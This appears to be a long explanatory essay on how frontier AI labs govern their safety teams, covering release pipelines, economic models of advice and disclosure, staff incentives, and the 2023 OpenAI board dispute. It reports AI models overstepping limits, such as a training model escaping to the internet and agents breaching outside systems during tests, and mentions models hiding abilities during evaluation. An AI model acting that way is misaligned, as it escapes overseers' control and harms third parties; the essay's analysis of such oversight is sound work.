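# Internal governance of safety teams inside AI labs: incentives, information and executive oversight

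## The people involved and the path a model takes to release

A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build the most capable general-purpose AI models, known as frontier models. Each of these labs also employs people to look for reasons why a model should be released later, released with restrictions, or not built at all. Those people work for executives who want to release it. Internal governance means the arrangements a lab uses to manage that conflict: who tests a model, who sees the results, who can block it, and how blocking it affects that person's career.

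### Who does what

The chief executive and the heads of research decide which models to train, how much computing power ("compute") each one gets, and when to release it. The launch team works under them. It consists of the researchers, engineers and product managers who have to train and release a particular model by a set date, and it knows that model best.

Safety staff are the employees whose job is to study, measure or reduce the risks of the lab's own models. Alignment researchers look for ways to make a model do what its developers intend. Internal evaluators test it for dangerous behaviour and for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer systems or helping someone build a biological weapon, and report the results to decision-makers. Others build safeguards, such as filters that block harmful requests, monitoring, and rules for closing abusive accounts. In an update on its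 voluntary commitments, OpenAI (2025) described "platform safety" teams that write the usage policies, watch how people use the models, act against violations and pass what they learn back to the safety teams upstream. Testing for severe risks is a separate job at OpenAI, and in December 2025 the company advertised for a head of preparedness to lead it, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI hiring senior preparedness lead as AI safety scrutiny grows* (2025).

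These jobs carry different incentives. A better-aligned model is usually a better product, and a working filter lets a launch go ahead, but an internal evaluator's most valuable finding is a reason to delay. So an outsider learns little from the number of people a lab has "working on safety" without also knowing how many of them do work that could turn up reasons to delay a release.

The board of directors can replace the chief executive, which formally makes it the strongest party. But outside directors work part-time and, as Schuett (2022) points out in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, depend heavily on executives for information. Outside evaluators are organisations separate from the lab that test its models or check its safety work. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four such evaluators: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. According to ITPro's *OpenAI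 pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, they are allowed access to unreleased models, source code, training data and engineers, depending on what each evaluation needs.

### From training plan to public release

A hypothetical lab is preparing a model called Heron. Heron's path to release roughly follows the one OpenAI has published for its own models, though details differ between labs.

Research leadership starts with a training plan. The launch team specifies the compute, the data and the expected abilities. Safety staff read the plan to work out which tests they will need, and the chief executive approves the spending. At this point the lab should already know what it will do if Heron turns out to be dangerous, because it has a safety framework, a published policy that states which model abilities trigger which safeguards and who decides. For example, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*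 (April 2025 version) bars the release of a model that reaches a "High" level of some dangerous ability until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk. It also requires safeguards during development for a model that reaches "Critical".

Such policies bind a lab only loosely. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the frameworks of twelve companies on 65 criteria adapted from aviation, nuclear power and other high-risk industries. The highest score was 34% and the median was 18%. Many elements were missing, and phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" left the companies discretion when it matters most. The scores rate only the documents, so a lab may behave better or worse than its policy. The law has begun to rely on these frameworks. California's SB-53 requires large developers to publish one and sets fines of up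 to $1 million for violating it, though Stelling and colleagues note that it is not yet clear exactly what counts as a violation. OpenAI (2026) has since published a separate governance framework to show how its practices fit the Californian and European rules.

Then training begins. The launch team produces logs and checkpoints (saved copies of the model at intermediate stages), and research leaders decide whether to carry on. This stage carries risks even though nobody outside the lab can use the model yet. On September 20, 2026, an OpenAI research model still in training exploited a misconfigured network setting and got limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report. Eight days after the incident, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that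 labs should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. OpenAI's aspiration is for this documentation to amount to a safety case, which is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. At Heron, safety staff would write the document, largely from records that the launch team keeps, and research leadership would decide whether the run continues.

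Next, the internal evaluators receive a checkpoint and test what it can do. The results depend a lot on elicitation, the effort put into getting a model to show its full ability during a test. Suppose Heron solves 3 of 20 hacking exercises when the evaluators simply ask it to, and 9 after they spend two more weeks writing better instructions and giving it proper tools. If the lab's threshold for "High" is 8, those two weeks of work change the rating and probably the launch date, though few real thresholds are this clear-cut. The evaluators choose the tests, but the launch team hands over the checkpoint, often late, and the executives set the schedule.

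OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes how further testing changed a model's rating in 2026. The company first judged that the model, Astra, might reach the Critical level for cyberattack. After gathering more evidence and running more evaluations, it concluded on September 1 that Astra was its first model to reach that level and needed stronger safeguards.

The evaluators turn their results into a risk report. OpenAI's framework, in an early version since replaced, had the preparedness team condense evaluations and forecasts into regular reports for a group of senior advisers, and collect proposed safeguards from the other safety teams to accompany them. Heron's report might run to eighty pages with a two-page summary. Most of the people who act on it will read only the summary, and none will rerun the tests.

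The advisers make a recommendation and the executives decide. At OpenAI, the leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. The executives therefore decide about risks they did not measure themselves. This can be defended because they have to weigh things that evaluators never see, but it makes the decision depend heavily on how much of the evaluators' findings reaches them. Ten of the twelve frameworks scored at least 50% for setting out a go/no-go procedure, but Stelling and colleagues found it unclear who held the final decision or a veto. For Heron, say, the advisers recommend internal use under monitoring and no public release until the filters stop more attacks. The chief executive accepts both recommendations but sets a public release date six weeks away, which gives the people building the filters a deadline.

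Labs use a model internally before they release it. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) define internal deployment as making a system available only to the organisation that developed it, and they expect the most advanced systems to appear there first. Labs have a strong motive to deploy models internally as soon as they can, because a model that can do AI research speeds up the lab's own research. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, sets out the company's safeguards for research, internal deployment and external deployment. According to IT之家's account of the document, employees can give an internal model access to the wider internet and to the company's Slack, code and infrastructure. Employees and monitoring software now produce the information about Heron, safety staff read it, and executives decide whether the model keeps running.

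Before the public release, the safeguard builders show how well their filters work, the launch team shows that the product is ready, and the executives decide again whether to proceed. After the release, Heron's users generate evidence that no test could have produced. The monitoring staff pass it to the evaluators, who by then are busy with Heron's successor.

### Principals and agents

Economists typically describe relations like these as a principal relying on an agent to do work that the principal cannot fully observe. The textbook case has one owner and one manager, but a lab has several such pairs, and they do not match the chain of command.

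The board relies on the executives to run the company and report honestly on its progress. The executives rely on safety staff to find dangers they could not find themselves. Safety staff rely on the launch team for checkpoints, a truthful account of how training went, and compute. Safety staff are the principals in this last relationship, but they have no authority over the launch team. The compute they need can be substantial. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, put the overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20% of compute, which other teams always have a use for. Safety staff therefore need the goodwill of the people whose work they may have to delay.

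Each of these relations contains an information asymmetry, meaning that one party to a decision knows something relevant that another does not. When the missing knowledge is a fact, it is called hidden information. For example, suppose the launch team changes Heron's training after the evaluators have taken their test copy, and an engineer notices that the new version writes much better attack code. Only the engineer knows that the evaluators' report is now out of date, even though nobody has lied and perhaps nobody has asked the engineer about it.

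Hidden effort is different. Go back to the hacking exercises, and imagine an evaluator who stops after the first day, at 3 out of 20. She reports that Heron showed no dangerous ability. A colleague who worked for three weeks on a weaker model and really did find nothing would write the same sentence, and an executive reading the two reports could not tell them apart. Asking the engineer to disclose the change would fix the first problem. It would do nothing for the second, where someone has to repeat the test or watch it happen. (Hidden effort occurs higher up as well: a board cannot easily see whether the chief executive read past the summary.)

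### Why a lab is a hard case

Any company with a risk department has these problems. They are severe in an AI lab, partly because the harms that worry people most may be rare and slow to appear. Suppose a chief executive thinks her safety team is equally likely to be useless or excellent. With a useless team, each release carries a 2% chance of a serious accident; with an excellent one, 0.2%. Ten releases go by without an accident. A useless team would have that clean record 81.7% of the time and an excellent team 98.0% of the time, so by Bayes' rule her confidence that the team is excellent should rise from 50% to only about 55%. That gives her little help in deciding whether to keep funding it. These numbers are invented, but whenever accidents are rare, a clean record is likely even without effective prevention, while the team's cost appears in every budget.

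Older industries dealt with this by learning from their accidents. Stelling and colleagues doubt that AI developers can rely on the same approach, because some of the possible harms are irreversible or global.

AI accidents may have stopped being rare in 2026. ITPro reported that California sued OpenAI that November, partly because the company's agents had broken into Hugging Face, which the state's attorney general alleged was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. If the allegation holds up, labs get much more feedback than the coin-flip example assumes, and a lab that records its small failures can learn from them. But it will learn only about the kinds of failure that happen on a small scale first, and nobody knows whether the worst kinds do.

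Assessing an unreleased model takes technical skill and access to the model, and only the lab can grant access. Before release, nearly everyone in a position to say that Heron is dangerous is therefore paid by the company that built it. Outside evaluators are few and work on terms the lab has agreed to. For example, thezvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Apollo Research's team inside OpenAI consists of six people for four months. Assessment is hard even with full access. Schuett (2023) observes in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* that dangerous abilities can arise unpredictably and go undetected, and a sufficiently capable model might hide what it can do during a test.

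### The Three Lines Model

Companies in banking and other industries commonly divide risk work using the Three Lines Model. The people who run operations form the first line and own the risks they create. Specialists in the second line support, monitor and challenge them. The third line is internal audit, a team independent of management that tells the board whether risk management works. The Institute of Internal Auditors, the professional body that maintains the model, revised it in July 2026 without changing the core structure, according to *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model* (Mims, 2026). The model is popular, but Schuett could find no good study of whether it reduces risk.

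A lab's launch team and the research leaders above it belong in the first line. Internal audit is the third line where it exists, and seven of the twelve frameworks scored zero on it. Safety staff are harder to place. Internal evaluators do second-line work, but the people who build safeguards are closer to the launch team because their filters are part of the product. If they also report on how well the filters work, they are assessing their own work. Alignment researchers whose methods go into Heron's training are in much the same position. The *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) accordingly recommends separate management for development and testing. Schuett would arguably give second-line duties to risk, legal and compliance departments rather than technical safety teams, because those teams rarely see risk management as their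 responsibility. He wrote that in 2022, before labs had safety frameworks, and it looks harder to follow now because a compliance department would probably struggle to determine that Astra had reached the Critical level.

Changing the evaluators' reporting lines has limited benefit. The IIA holds that second-line staff are never fully independent of management, whoever they report to, because their work is part of how management makes decisions. Schuett, citing earlier research on the three lines model, reports that they may also fail to notice that they see only what the first line chooses to show them.

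## What each party knows and what gets passed upward

Suppose Heron can write working attack code, but the chief executive approves its release believing it cannot. This could have happened in four ways.

Maybe nobody looked, because the evaluators had no test for that kind of attack or ran out of time before launch. Or someone knew and withheld it, such as an engineer on the launch team who saw the code and decided that the week before launch was a bad time to mention it. Or people softened the message as they passed it up. The evaluator wrote that Heron broke into 9 of 20 systems and would probably manage more with better tools, her manager shortened this to "moderate cyber ability, close to the threshold", and the chief executive's summary mentioned "manageable cyber risk". Or the chief executive received the full message but could not verify it. She knew that the evaluators worry more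 than she does and had given a similar warning about the previous model, so she attributed this one to their temperament.

The remedy depends on why executives did not act on a risk. A hotline for worried employees will not help if nobody ran the relevant test, and neither will more testing if the chief executive already has the warning and does not believe it. If managers soften what they pass on, the simplest fix is probably to let the evaluator send her own summary to the people who decide.

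A message can soften as it moves up through management even when everyone acts in good faith. Suppose a report passes through three managers, and each drops any given caveat 20% of the time because the next reader is busy. The caveat would reach the chief executive about 51% of the time, and when it didn't, the chief executive couldn't see that it had been dropped.

### What executives know and safety staff do not

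Information also gets lost on its way down. Executives usually know the launch date before the evaluators do. They also know what the company has promised its customers, what the next model is for and how much compute it will get. All of this affects which tests are worth running.

Suppose the sales team has signed a contract for Heron to work with a hospital group's patient records from March. An evaluator who knew this would test whether a malicious email could get Heron to leak the records, while one who didn't would probably spend the time on the standard list of tests. Training plans matter too, because they affect how to interpret a score. Scoring 5 out of 20 on the hacking exercises, against a threshold of 8, is reassuring if Heron is finished, but much less so if research leadership intends to train it on code for another two months.

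The gap may be widest for models that a lab uses internally. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) lists facts that labs should report about these models, including the tasks they do, how long they run without human steering, what share of changes to the training pipeline a human expert reviews, and roughly how many employees have access. The list is meant for regulators and the public, but Charnock and colleagues add that disclosure would also reassure board members and safety teams, which suggests that they do not always have these facts. Stix and colleagues propose that a dedicated team, supervised by a board, monitor internal deployment, and that test results and safety measures be shared with cleared staff before internal use begins.

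Executives keep plans to themselves because plans leak, contracts are confidential, and dates move. They also have a respectable reason to withhold the launch date from an evaluator, which is meant to keep her from bending her results to fit it, although she can usually guess the date from how long she has the checkpoint. That reason doesn't justify hiding the hospital contract from her.

### Advice that nobody can check

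Some of what safety staff know is judgement. An evaluator may have a good sense of how dangerous Heron will be once a million people are using it, but cannot prove it before the release. Economists call a message of this kind cheap talk, because the speaker gives up nothing by sending it and the listener cannot verify it. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out how much information gets through when the speaker and listener want somewhat different things.

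The simplest version of their model fits an adviser and an executive. Heron's risk is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely beforehand. Only the adviser knows this number. The executive picks a level of caution and wants it to equal the risk exactly. The adviser wants it to be higher than the risk by an amount b, perhaps because she gives more weight to harm to outsiders. Each suffers a loss equal to the square of the distance between the level he picks and the level they wanted. Both know b.

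The adviser cannot credibly report an exact number in this situation. Suppose the true risk is 0.5 and b is 0.1, so she wants the executive to act as if the risk were 0.6. If he believed whatever number he heard, she would report 0.6. He can work this out, so he subtracts 0.1 from anything she tells him. She then has to report 0.7 to get 0.6, but he can work that out too, so he subtracts more.

She can still report honestly in broad categories, provided they are so broad that exaggerating into the next one would bring more caution than even she wants. Suppose she reports only whether the risk is below or above some boundary a. He sets caution at his best guess of the risk, which is the middle of the range she reports, so a/2 for "below" and (1 + a)/2 for "above". For her to report honestly on both sides of the boundary, she must be indifferent between the two reports when the risk is exactly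 a. The caution she wants at that point, a + b, must therefore lie halfway between his two responses, which gives a = 1/2 − 2b, or 0.3 when b is 0.1.

A report of "below 0.3" leads to a caution level of 0.15, and a report of "above 0.3" leads to 0.65. When the risk is 0.3, the adviser wants a caution level of 0.4, which is 0.25 away from both. When the risk is 0.2, she wants 0.3. She tells the truth because a truthful report leaves caution 0.15 too low, while exaggerating would make it 0.35 too high.

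The same reasoning limits the number of categories. Each one has to be wider than the one below it by 4b, or the adviser would be tempted to exaggerate across the boundary. If there are N categories and the lowest has width w, the widths add up to Nw + 2N(N−1)b, which must equal 1. Since w has to be positive, N categories are possible only if 2N(N−1)b < 1. With b at 0.1, three categories would need a total width of more than 1.2, so two is the most. With b at 0.25, two categories would leave the lower one with no width, so only one category is possible and the adviser can convey nothing.

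| Extra caution the adviser wants (b) | Most distinct messages | Executive's average loss when he acts on her advice | Executive's average loss if she decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.003 | 0.0001 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.016 | 0.0025 |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0.031 | 0.010 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 0.083 | 0.063 |

These values of b are invented, but the finding that a cautious adviser's warnings lose more detail than her reassurances does not depend on them. In the case with two messages, "below 0.3" is fairly precise, while "above 0.3" covers everything from a nuisance to a disaster, and the executive cannot tell 0.35 from 0.95. For a launch-team lead who wants 0.1 less caution than the executive, the boundary moves to 0.7 and the pattern reverses, so the executive ought to give unusual weight to an alarm from the launch team.

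The vagueness hurts the adviser too. If she could bind herself to report the true number, her average loss at b = 0.1 would fall from 0.041 to 0.01, but she has no way to make a precise warning believable.

The last column of the table shows that the executive does better in every row by handing over the decision than by acting on advice, which supports letting safety staff make some decisions themselves. This support is weaker than it seems because the executive in the model knows nothing that the adviser doesn't, while a real executive knows about the hospital contract and the next training run.

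The model also describes a single conversation. Real evaluators build up track records, which should help, though slowly where accidents are rare. On the other hand, the formula gives the most that can get through. There is always a second stable outcome in which the executive ignores the adviser and she, knowing this, stops trying to be informative. (The mathematics has needed one repair. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) "Strategic Information Transmission"*, found incorrect statements in the proof that such categories exist, and supplied a correct proof. The theorem stands.)

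### Evidence that can be checked

Much of what evaluators produce is evidence that others can check, rather than only judgement. An executive can have someone else read a log of Heron breaking into nine systems and repeat the test. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* traces the theory of such evidence to Grossman (1981) and Milgrom (1981), who assumed that people can withhold information but cannot lie.

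The outlook is much better under that assumption. Suppose the chief executive knows that the launch team ran the 20 hacking exercises and wants the release. If Heron solved none of them, the team will show her the log, so if the team stays silent, she can infer that Heron solved at least one. A team whose model solved exactly one will then also want to show its log, because otherwise she will assume something worse. The same logic applies at two, three and so on, until the team would hide only the worst possible result, which she could infer from its silence.

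All of this depends on her knowing that the team ran the test. Ronald Dye, an accounting theorist, showed in 1985 that people can keep hiding bad news when the audience is unsure whether they have any news.

Suppose there are 100 models, 50 of them high-risk, and a team that reports low results but keeps quiet about high ones. If the team tests every model, it reports 50 low results, and the 50 models it says nothing about are all high-risk. If it tests only 60, it reports 30 low-risk models and says nothing about the 30 high-risk ones it finds or the 40 models it never tested, half of which are high-risk. It is then silent about 70 models, 50 of them high-risk, so the probability that any one of these is high-risk falls from 1 to 0.71. If the team tests only 20, it is silent about 90 models, 50 of them high-risk, and the probability is 0.56. The chief executive started at 0.5, so in that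 case she learns almost nothing from the team's silence.

When people often don't test for problems, someone who finds one and keeps quiet is less likely to be suspected, because their silence could mean they never looked. This also creates a bad incentive, since a lab that tests less attracts less suspicion when it reports nothing.

The remedy is to set the list of tests and register it with someone outside the launch team before the evaluators receive the checkpoint. The chief executive then knows which results should exist. If the register lists twelve tests and Heron's report contains eleven results, she can ask for the twelfth. The evaluators might have a good reason for not running that test, such as a broken test environment, but they will have to explain why.

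A register also stops people from reporting only the reassuring results. Suppose a dangerous Heron has a 30% chance of looking harmless on any one test, and the tests are independent. A team that runs ten tests has a 97% chance of getting at least one reassuring result, but the chance that all ten are reassuring is only about 6 in a million. Real tests overlap, so the gap between these probabilities would be smaller, but a reader who sees three reassuring results still needs to know how many tests the team ran.

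Registration cannot ensure that tests are run well, and people can weaken a test in several ways while still technically carrying it out. New models also surprise people, so evaluators must be free to add unplanned tests. They can do this without making the register less reliable if they record each new test before running it and report the result whatever it is. Evaluators who expect trouble over missing results may also register fewer tests, though a board member can at least notice a short list.

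### Incidents that labs discovered late

An incident log may be empty because incidents have not yet been found or reported. In August 2026, OpenAI learned that in June one of its agents had accessed a portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three outside organisations during misconfigured tests. The breaches dated back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

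The OpenAI case is a fairly clear example of nobody having looked, or at least not in the right place. For about two months, the company could not have told its executives or board because it did not know. The Anthropic dates are harder to interpret. Anthropic may have spent part of the months before disclosure investigating what it had already discovered, so that gap is only an upper limit on how long detection took.

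Delays in noticing incidents affect decisions about release. If a lab has one incident a month and takes two months to notice each, there are about two it does not know about on any given day. With that delay, the lab will not notice anything Heron does wrong in the six weeks before its public release until after the release. Someone has to search the logs sooner, since rules about reporting cannot shorten the delay. A board that wants to know how far to trust a clean record could ask how long the lab took to notice its last few incidents.

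### OpenAI's board and its chief executive

The best-documented dispute over what reached a lab's board was at OpenAI. On November 17, 2023, the board removed Sam Altman as chief executive, and four days later it decided to reinstate him. The participants still disagree about what happened. Several have testified under oath in a lawsuit against OpenAI by Elon Musk, one of its co-founders, which went to trial in 2026.

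Transformer's *Sam Altman was 'outright lying to the board', says former board member* transcribes a 2024 interview with Helen Toner, one of the four directors who voted to remove Altman from OpenAI. She said the board learned of ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 from Twitter. She also said Altman had on multiple occasions given the directors inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes, which left them unable to judge how well those processes worked. According to Toner, Altman was the board's main source of information about the company and had a harmless-sounding explanation for each incident, but by late 2023 the four no longer believed him.

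Shivon Zilis, another former director, testified that the board had "voiced extreme concern" about the release of ChatGPT without any communication with it, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026). Her testimony supports part of Toner's account, but she is not a neutral witness because she works for one of Musk's companies and has four children with him.

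Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, made the most specific claim about safety. She testified that Altman had told her the legal department had cleared a new model to skip the internal board that reviews models before release. *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI's Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting Stuff* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that she answered "no" when asked whether he was telling the truth. She had checked with Jason Kwon, the head of the legal department, and found that his account did not match Altman's, according to Exame's *Ex-CTO da OpenAI diz em tribunal que Sam Altman mentiu* (2026).

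The directors heard of this episode secondhand. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and a director, wrote a 52-page memo for the three independent directors at their request. According to the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, most or all of the memo's screenshots came from Murati. The memo had a section on the safety review, apparently of GPT-4 Turbo, but Sutskever had not spoken to Kwon about it. He testified that he did not know whether the model had gone through the review. He also had not spoken to several other people named in the memo. When asked why, he said it had not occurred to him. The memo suggested people for the directors to interview, but he did not recall any discussion of interviewing them. He said the episode had taught him how important firsthand knowledge is, and that secondhand knowledge is a reason to investigate further.

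A serious allegation had thus reached the board unverified. It was unusually easy to check, since a safety review ought to leave records and Kwon could have answered the question himself. Schuett wants labs to assign this kind of check to internal audit. But the directors were working in secret, and questions to Kwon might well have got back to Altman. Sutskever had sent the memo by disappearing email and kept it from Altman, who he thought would find a way to make the discussions go away. Toner said the directors told almost nobody because they expected Altman to do everything he could to stop them.

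Altman testified that he is "an honest and trustworthy businessperson" (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'*). He called his removal an "incredible betrayal" and said the board had given little justification beyond the claim that he had not been forthcoming (Quartz, 2026). Other testimony helps him. Murati, the source of most of the evidence, said she had wanted him to stay and had pressed the directors for a fuller justification. Sutskever signed the letter asking for Altman's return and said he did so to try to save the company.

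Another of Toner's complaints is also less clear-cut than it sounds. She said that Altman lied to other directors to get her off the board after she co-wrote a paper that was more favorable to Anthropic than to OpenAI. Fortune (2024) reported that the paper enraged him. Sutskever testified that he too thought publishing it was close to "obviously inappropriate" for a director, and that he had at one point supported her leaving.

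The law firm WilmerHale reviewed Altman's removal for a committee of OpenAI's new board, conducting dozens of interviews and examining more than 30,000 documents. According to a summary OpenAI published in March 2024, WilmerHale found that the old board removed him because trust had broken down, not because of concerns about product safety, security or the pace of development. It found that the board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". It also found that the directors had moved quickly, without a full inquiry or giving him a chance to respond. Bret Taylor, who chairs the new board, told reporters that the old one had acted in good faith, according to O'Brien and Hadero.

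When Taylor answered Toner in 2024, he cited the finding about product safety and the fact that over 95% of employees had asked for Altman's return. Toner attributed their support partly to fear of retaliation and partly to a share sale that was about to make some of them rich. The finding about product safety does not contradict her, because a director can lose trust in a chief executive over what he told her about safety reviews without believing that any particular product was dangerous. WilmerHale also found that the old board's public statement, which accused Altman of not being "consistently candid", accurately gave the board's reasons.

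Whether Altman misinformed the board about safety is harder to settle. OpenAI released only the summary of WilmerHale's report, and Toner and her fellow director Tasha McCauley complained that employees, the press and the public never saw the report. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether WilmerHale looked into the claim about the skipped review or what it concluded. They are in much the same position as the directors were with Sutskever's memo. The May 2026 jury verdict against Musk (Tabios 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*) does not settle the question either, because his suit was about whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose.

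The claim about ChatGPT is the best supported, because two former directors have made it, one of them in court. The claim about the safety review rests mainly on Murati's sworn account of what two men told her.

According to Toner, two executives began telling the directors about their own experiences with Altman mostly in October 2023, nearly a year after ChatGPT came out. Sutskever, who was also a director, testified that he had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year. He said it had not seemed feasible until several directors left and the majority was no longer "obviously friendly" with Altman. So even within the board, he shared his view of the chief executive with the other directors only once he thought they might act on it.

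## Pay, careers and budgets

An internal evaluator who wants to challenge the chief executive is in a weaker position than Sutskever was. Her manager decides whether she is promoted, executives decide how much compute she gets, and much of her wealth may be in shares she cannot sell yet.

### What people at a lab stand to gain

The best figures on equity come from Anthropic, which published its prospectus for a stock-market listing on October 26, 2026. Many of its staff hold stock options, which are rights to buy shares at a fixed price. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires* reports that the options outstanding in June were worth $98.2 billion more than they would cost to exercise. An equal split among the company's 5,300 employees at the end of September would be about $18.5 million each. The real split is surely very unequal, and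 former employees probably hold some of the options.

Safety staff usually hold the same equity as everyone else, so a successful launch enriches the evaluators who tested the model along with the people who built it. For most employees this incentive is weak, because one engineer's work barely moves the share price. It is stronger for an evaluator whose report could delay a flagship model. If she owns shares worth $5 million and a delay would lower the share price by 3%, the delay would cost her $150,000. If releasing on time carries a 2% chance of an accident that would halve the share price, the expected cost to her is only $50,000. Her shares therefore give her a reason to favour release, even if the accident would do far more damage to outsiders than the whole company is worth. Equity still gives her some reason to care about accidents, roughly as much as any shareholder has.

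It matters a lot whether a safety employee can keep her shares if she leaves. About $50.1 billion of the option value at Anthropic had vested by June, so the holders had earned it. The other $48.1 billion was still conditional, and such conditions normally include staying at the company. (At OpenAI, exit agreements once put even vested equity at risk.) Having already sold some shares makes it easier for her to risk her job. In 2025 Anthropic let people with at least two years' service sell up to 20% of their shares, to a maximum of $2 million each, according to The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month*.

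Promotion tends to favour the launch team too, because engineers can point to the model they helped release. When an evaluator prevents an accident, her colleagues see only the delay she caused. Publishing gives safety researchers a career partly independent of the lab, since papers earn them a reputation at universities and other labs. But a new discovery makes a better paper than carefully rerunning the same tests on another checkpoint, and the lab usually controls what its staff publish.

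Belief in the mission also motivates safety staff. Many took the job because they think AI could do enormous harm, and they would check carefully without a bonus. That belief can also push people towards speed, because someone who thinks the world is safer with their own lab in front will see any delay as dangerous. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi reads Anthropic's core plan as using its AI to build better AI, and notes its claim that rivals will beat it if it doesn't. On his reading, Anthropic will not slow down unless the rest of the industry does.

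Employees at Anthropic and OpenAI told Axios in November that they feared their leaders would put profit before safety, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*. An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that the company might "slow down or hold back even when it costs us". That statement is compatible with thezvi's reading, since a lab can hold back one model without slowing down in general, but it leaves an evaluator unsure how her report would be received.

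### Paying for the work that managers can measure

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, try to explain why employers pay fixed wages even when they can measure output well and workers respond strongly to incentives. They argue that most jobs contain several tasks, and that rewarding the task managers can measure draws effort away from the others.

A simplified version of their model describes an engineer who divides her effort between shipping (e1) and careful checking (e2). Managers can see shipping and reward it at a rate β, which covers bonuses, promotion and praise. They cannot measure careful checking, so only her own motivation sustains it, at a rate m. The burden of her effort is ½e1² + ½e2² + δe1e2. The squared terms make each extra hour on a task more tiring than the last. When δ is positive, the final term makes each task more tiring the more she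 works on the other.

She chooses e1 and e2 to make βe1 + me2, minus the cost, as large as possible. She therefore adds effort to each task until the last bit costs as much as it returns:

β = e1 + δe2 and m = e2 + δe1

Solving these together gives:

e1 = (β − δm)/(1 − δ²) and e2 = (m − δβ)/(1 − δ²)

Let m be 1 and δ be 0.5. When β is 1, she puts 0.67 into each task. When managers double β to 2, shipping triples and checking stops, although she cares about checking as much as before.

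| Reward for shipping (β) | Shipping (δ = 0.5) | Checking (δ = 0.5) | Checking if the tasks help each other (δ = −0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.67 |
| 1.0 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 2.00 |
| 1.5 | 1.33 | 0.33 | 2.33 |
| 2.0 | 2.00 | 0.00 | 2.67 |

In the last column, each task makes the other easier, so a bigger reward for shipping also produces more checking. This could happen if the tests that catch dangerous behaviour also catch bugs that would embarrass the company at launch. The two tasks may often help each other for alignment researchers whose methods improve the product, but they mostly don't for evaluators in the last week before a deadline.

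The model also shows how much a company should pay for shipping. Suppose a unit of effort on either task is worth 2 to the company. Paying the full 2 for shipping would end checking. Each extra unit of shipping displaces δ units of checking, here 0.5, so the rate that gives the company and the engineer the largest combined gain is 2 − (0.5 × 2), or 1. A company that pays this rate would still get less checking than the public would want, because its valuation of checking leaves out harm to outsiders. If including that harm raised the value of checking to 2.5, the best rate would fall to 0.75 and checking would rise from 0.67 to 0.83.

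These results rest on strong assumptions, including that rewards rise in a straight line with effort and that managers measure shipping without error. The full model allows for error, and for workers who dislike the risk it adds to their pay. The formulas hold only while both efforts are positive; above β = 2, checking stays at zero. The most doubtful assumption is that m is fixed. Large launch bonuses might persuade staff that nobody values checking, which would lower m and reduce checking further. But a lab that hires people who care a great deal has some protection. With m at 3, for example, checking would continue until β reached 6.

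There is some evidence for this trade-off outside AI. Caskey and Ozel (2017), in *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety*, found injury rates 5–15% higher at firms that met or just beat analysts' profit forecasts. This suggests that managers close to a financial target cut back on safety to reach it, though the study can't rule out every other explanation. The finding is relevant to Anthropic, which now faces such forecasts as a listed company. IBTimes UK reported that Anthropic's shares had fallen below their listing price by late November.

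Holmstrom and Milgrom recommend splitting jobs so that easily measured tasks sit in one job with strong incentives and hard-to-measure tasks sit in another with weak ones. Labs do part of this when they employ evaluators separately from the launch team, but they give both groups the same shares.

### Compute and staff

Budgets are also incentives, because a safety researcher needs compute to run the experiments that lead to papers and promotion. OpenAI made the best-known promise of compute in July 2023, when it set up Superalignment, a team working on how to control AI systems much smarter than people. *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) committed "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to the effort.

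*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) reports that the team never received that share, according to people familiar with its work. Quartz, summarising the report, wrote that OpenAI's leadership repeatedly turned down the team's requests for the chips it needed, and that the team's budget never came close to 20%. Jan Leike, who led the team with Sutskever, wrote when he resigned in May 2024 that it had sometimes been "struggling for compute", and OpenAI dissolved the team that month. According to Tech Brew, the New Yorker two years later put the team's share at around 1–2%, on the oldest hardware.

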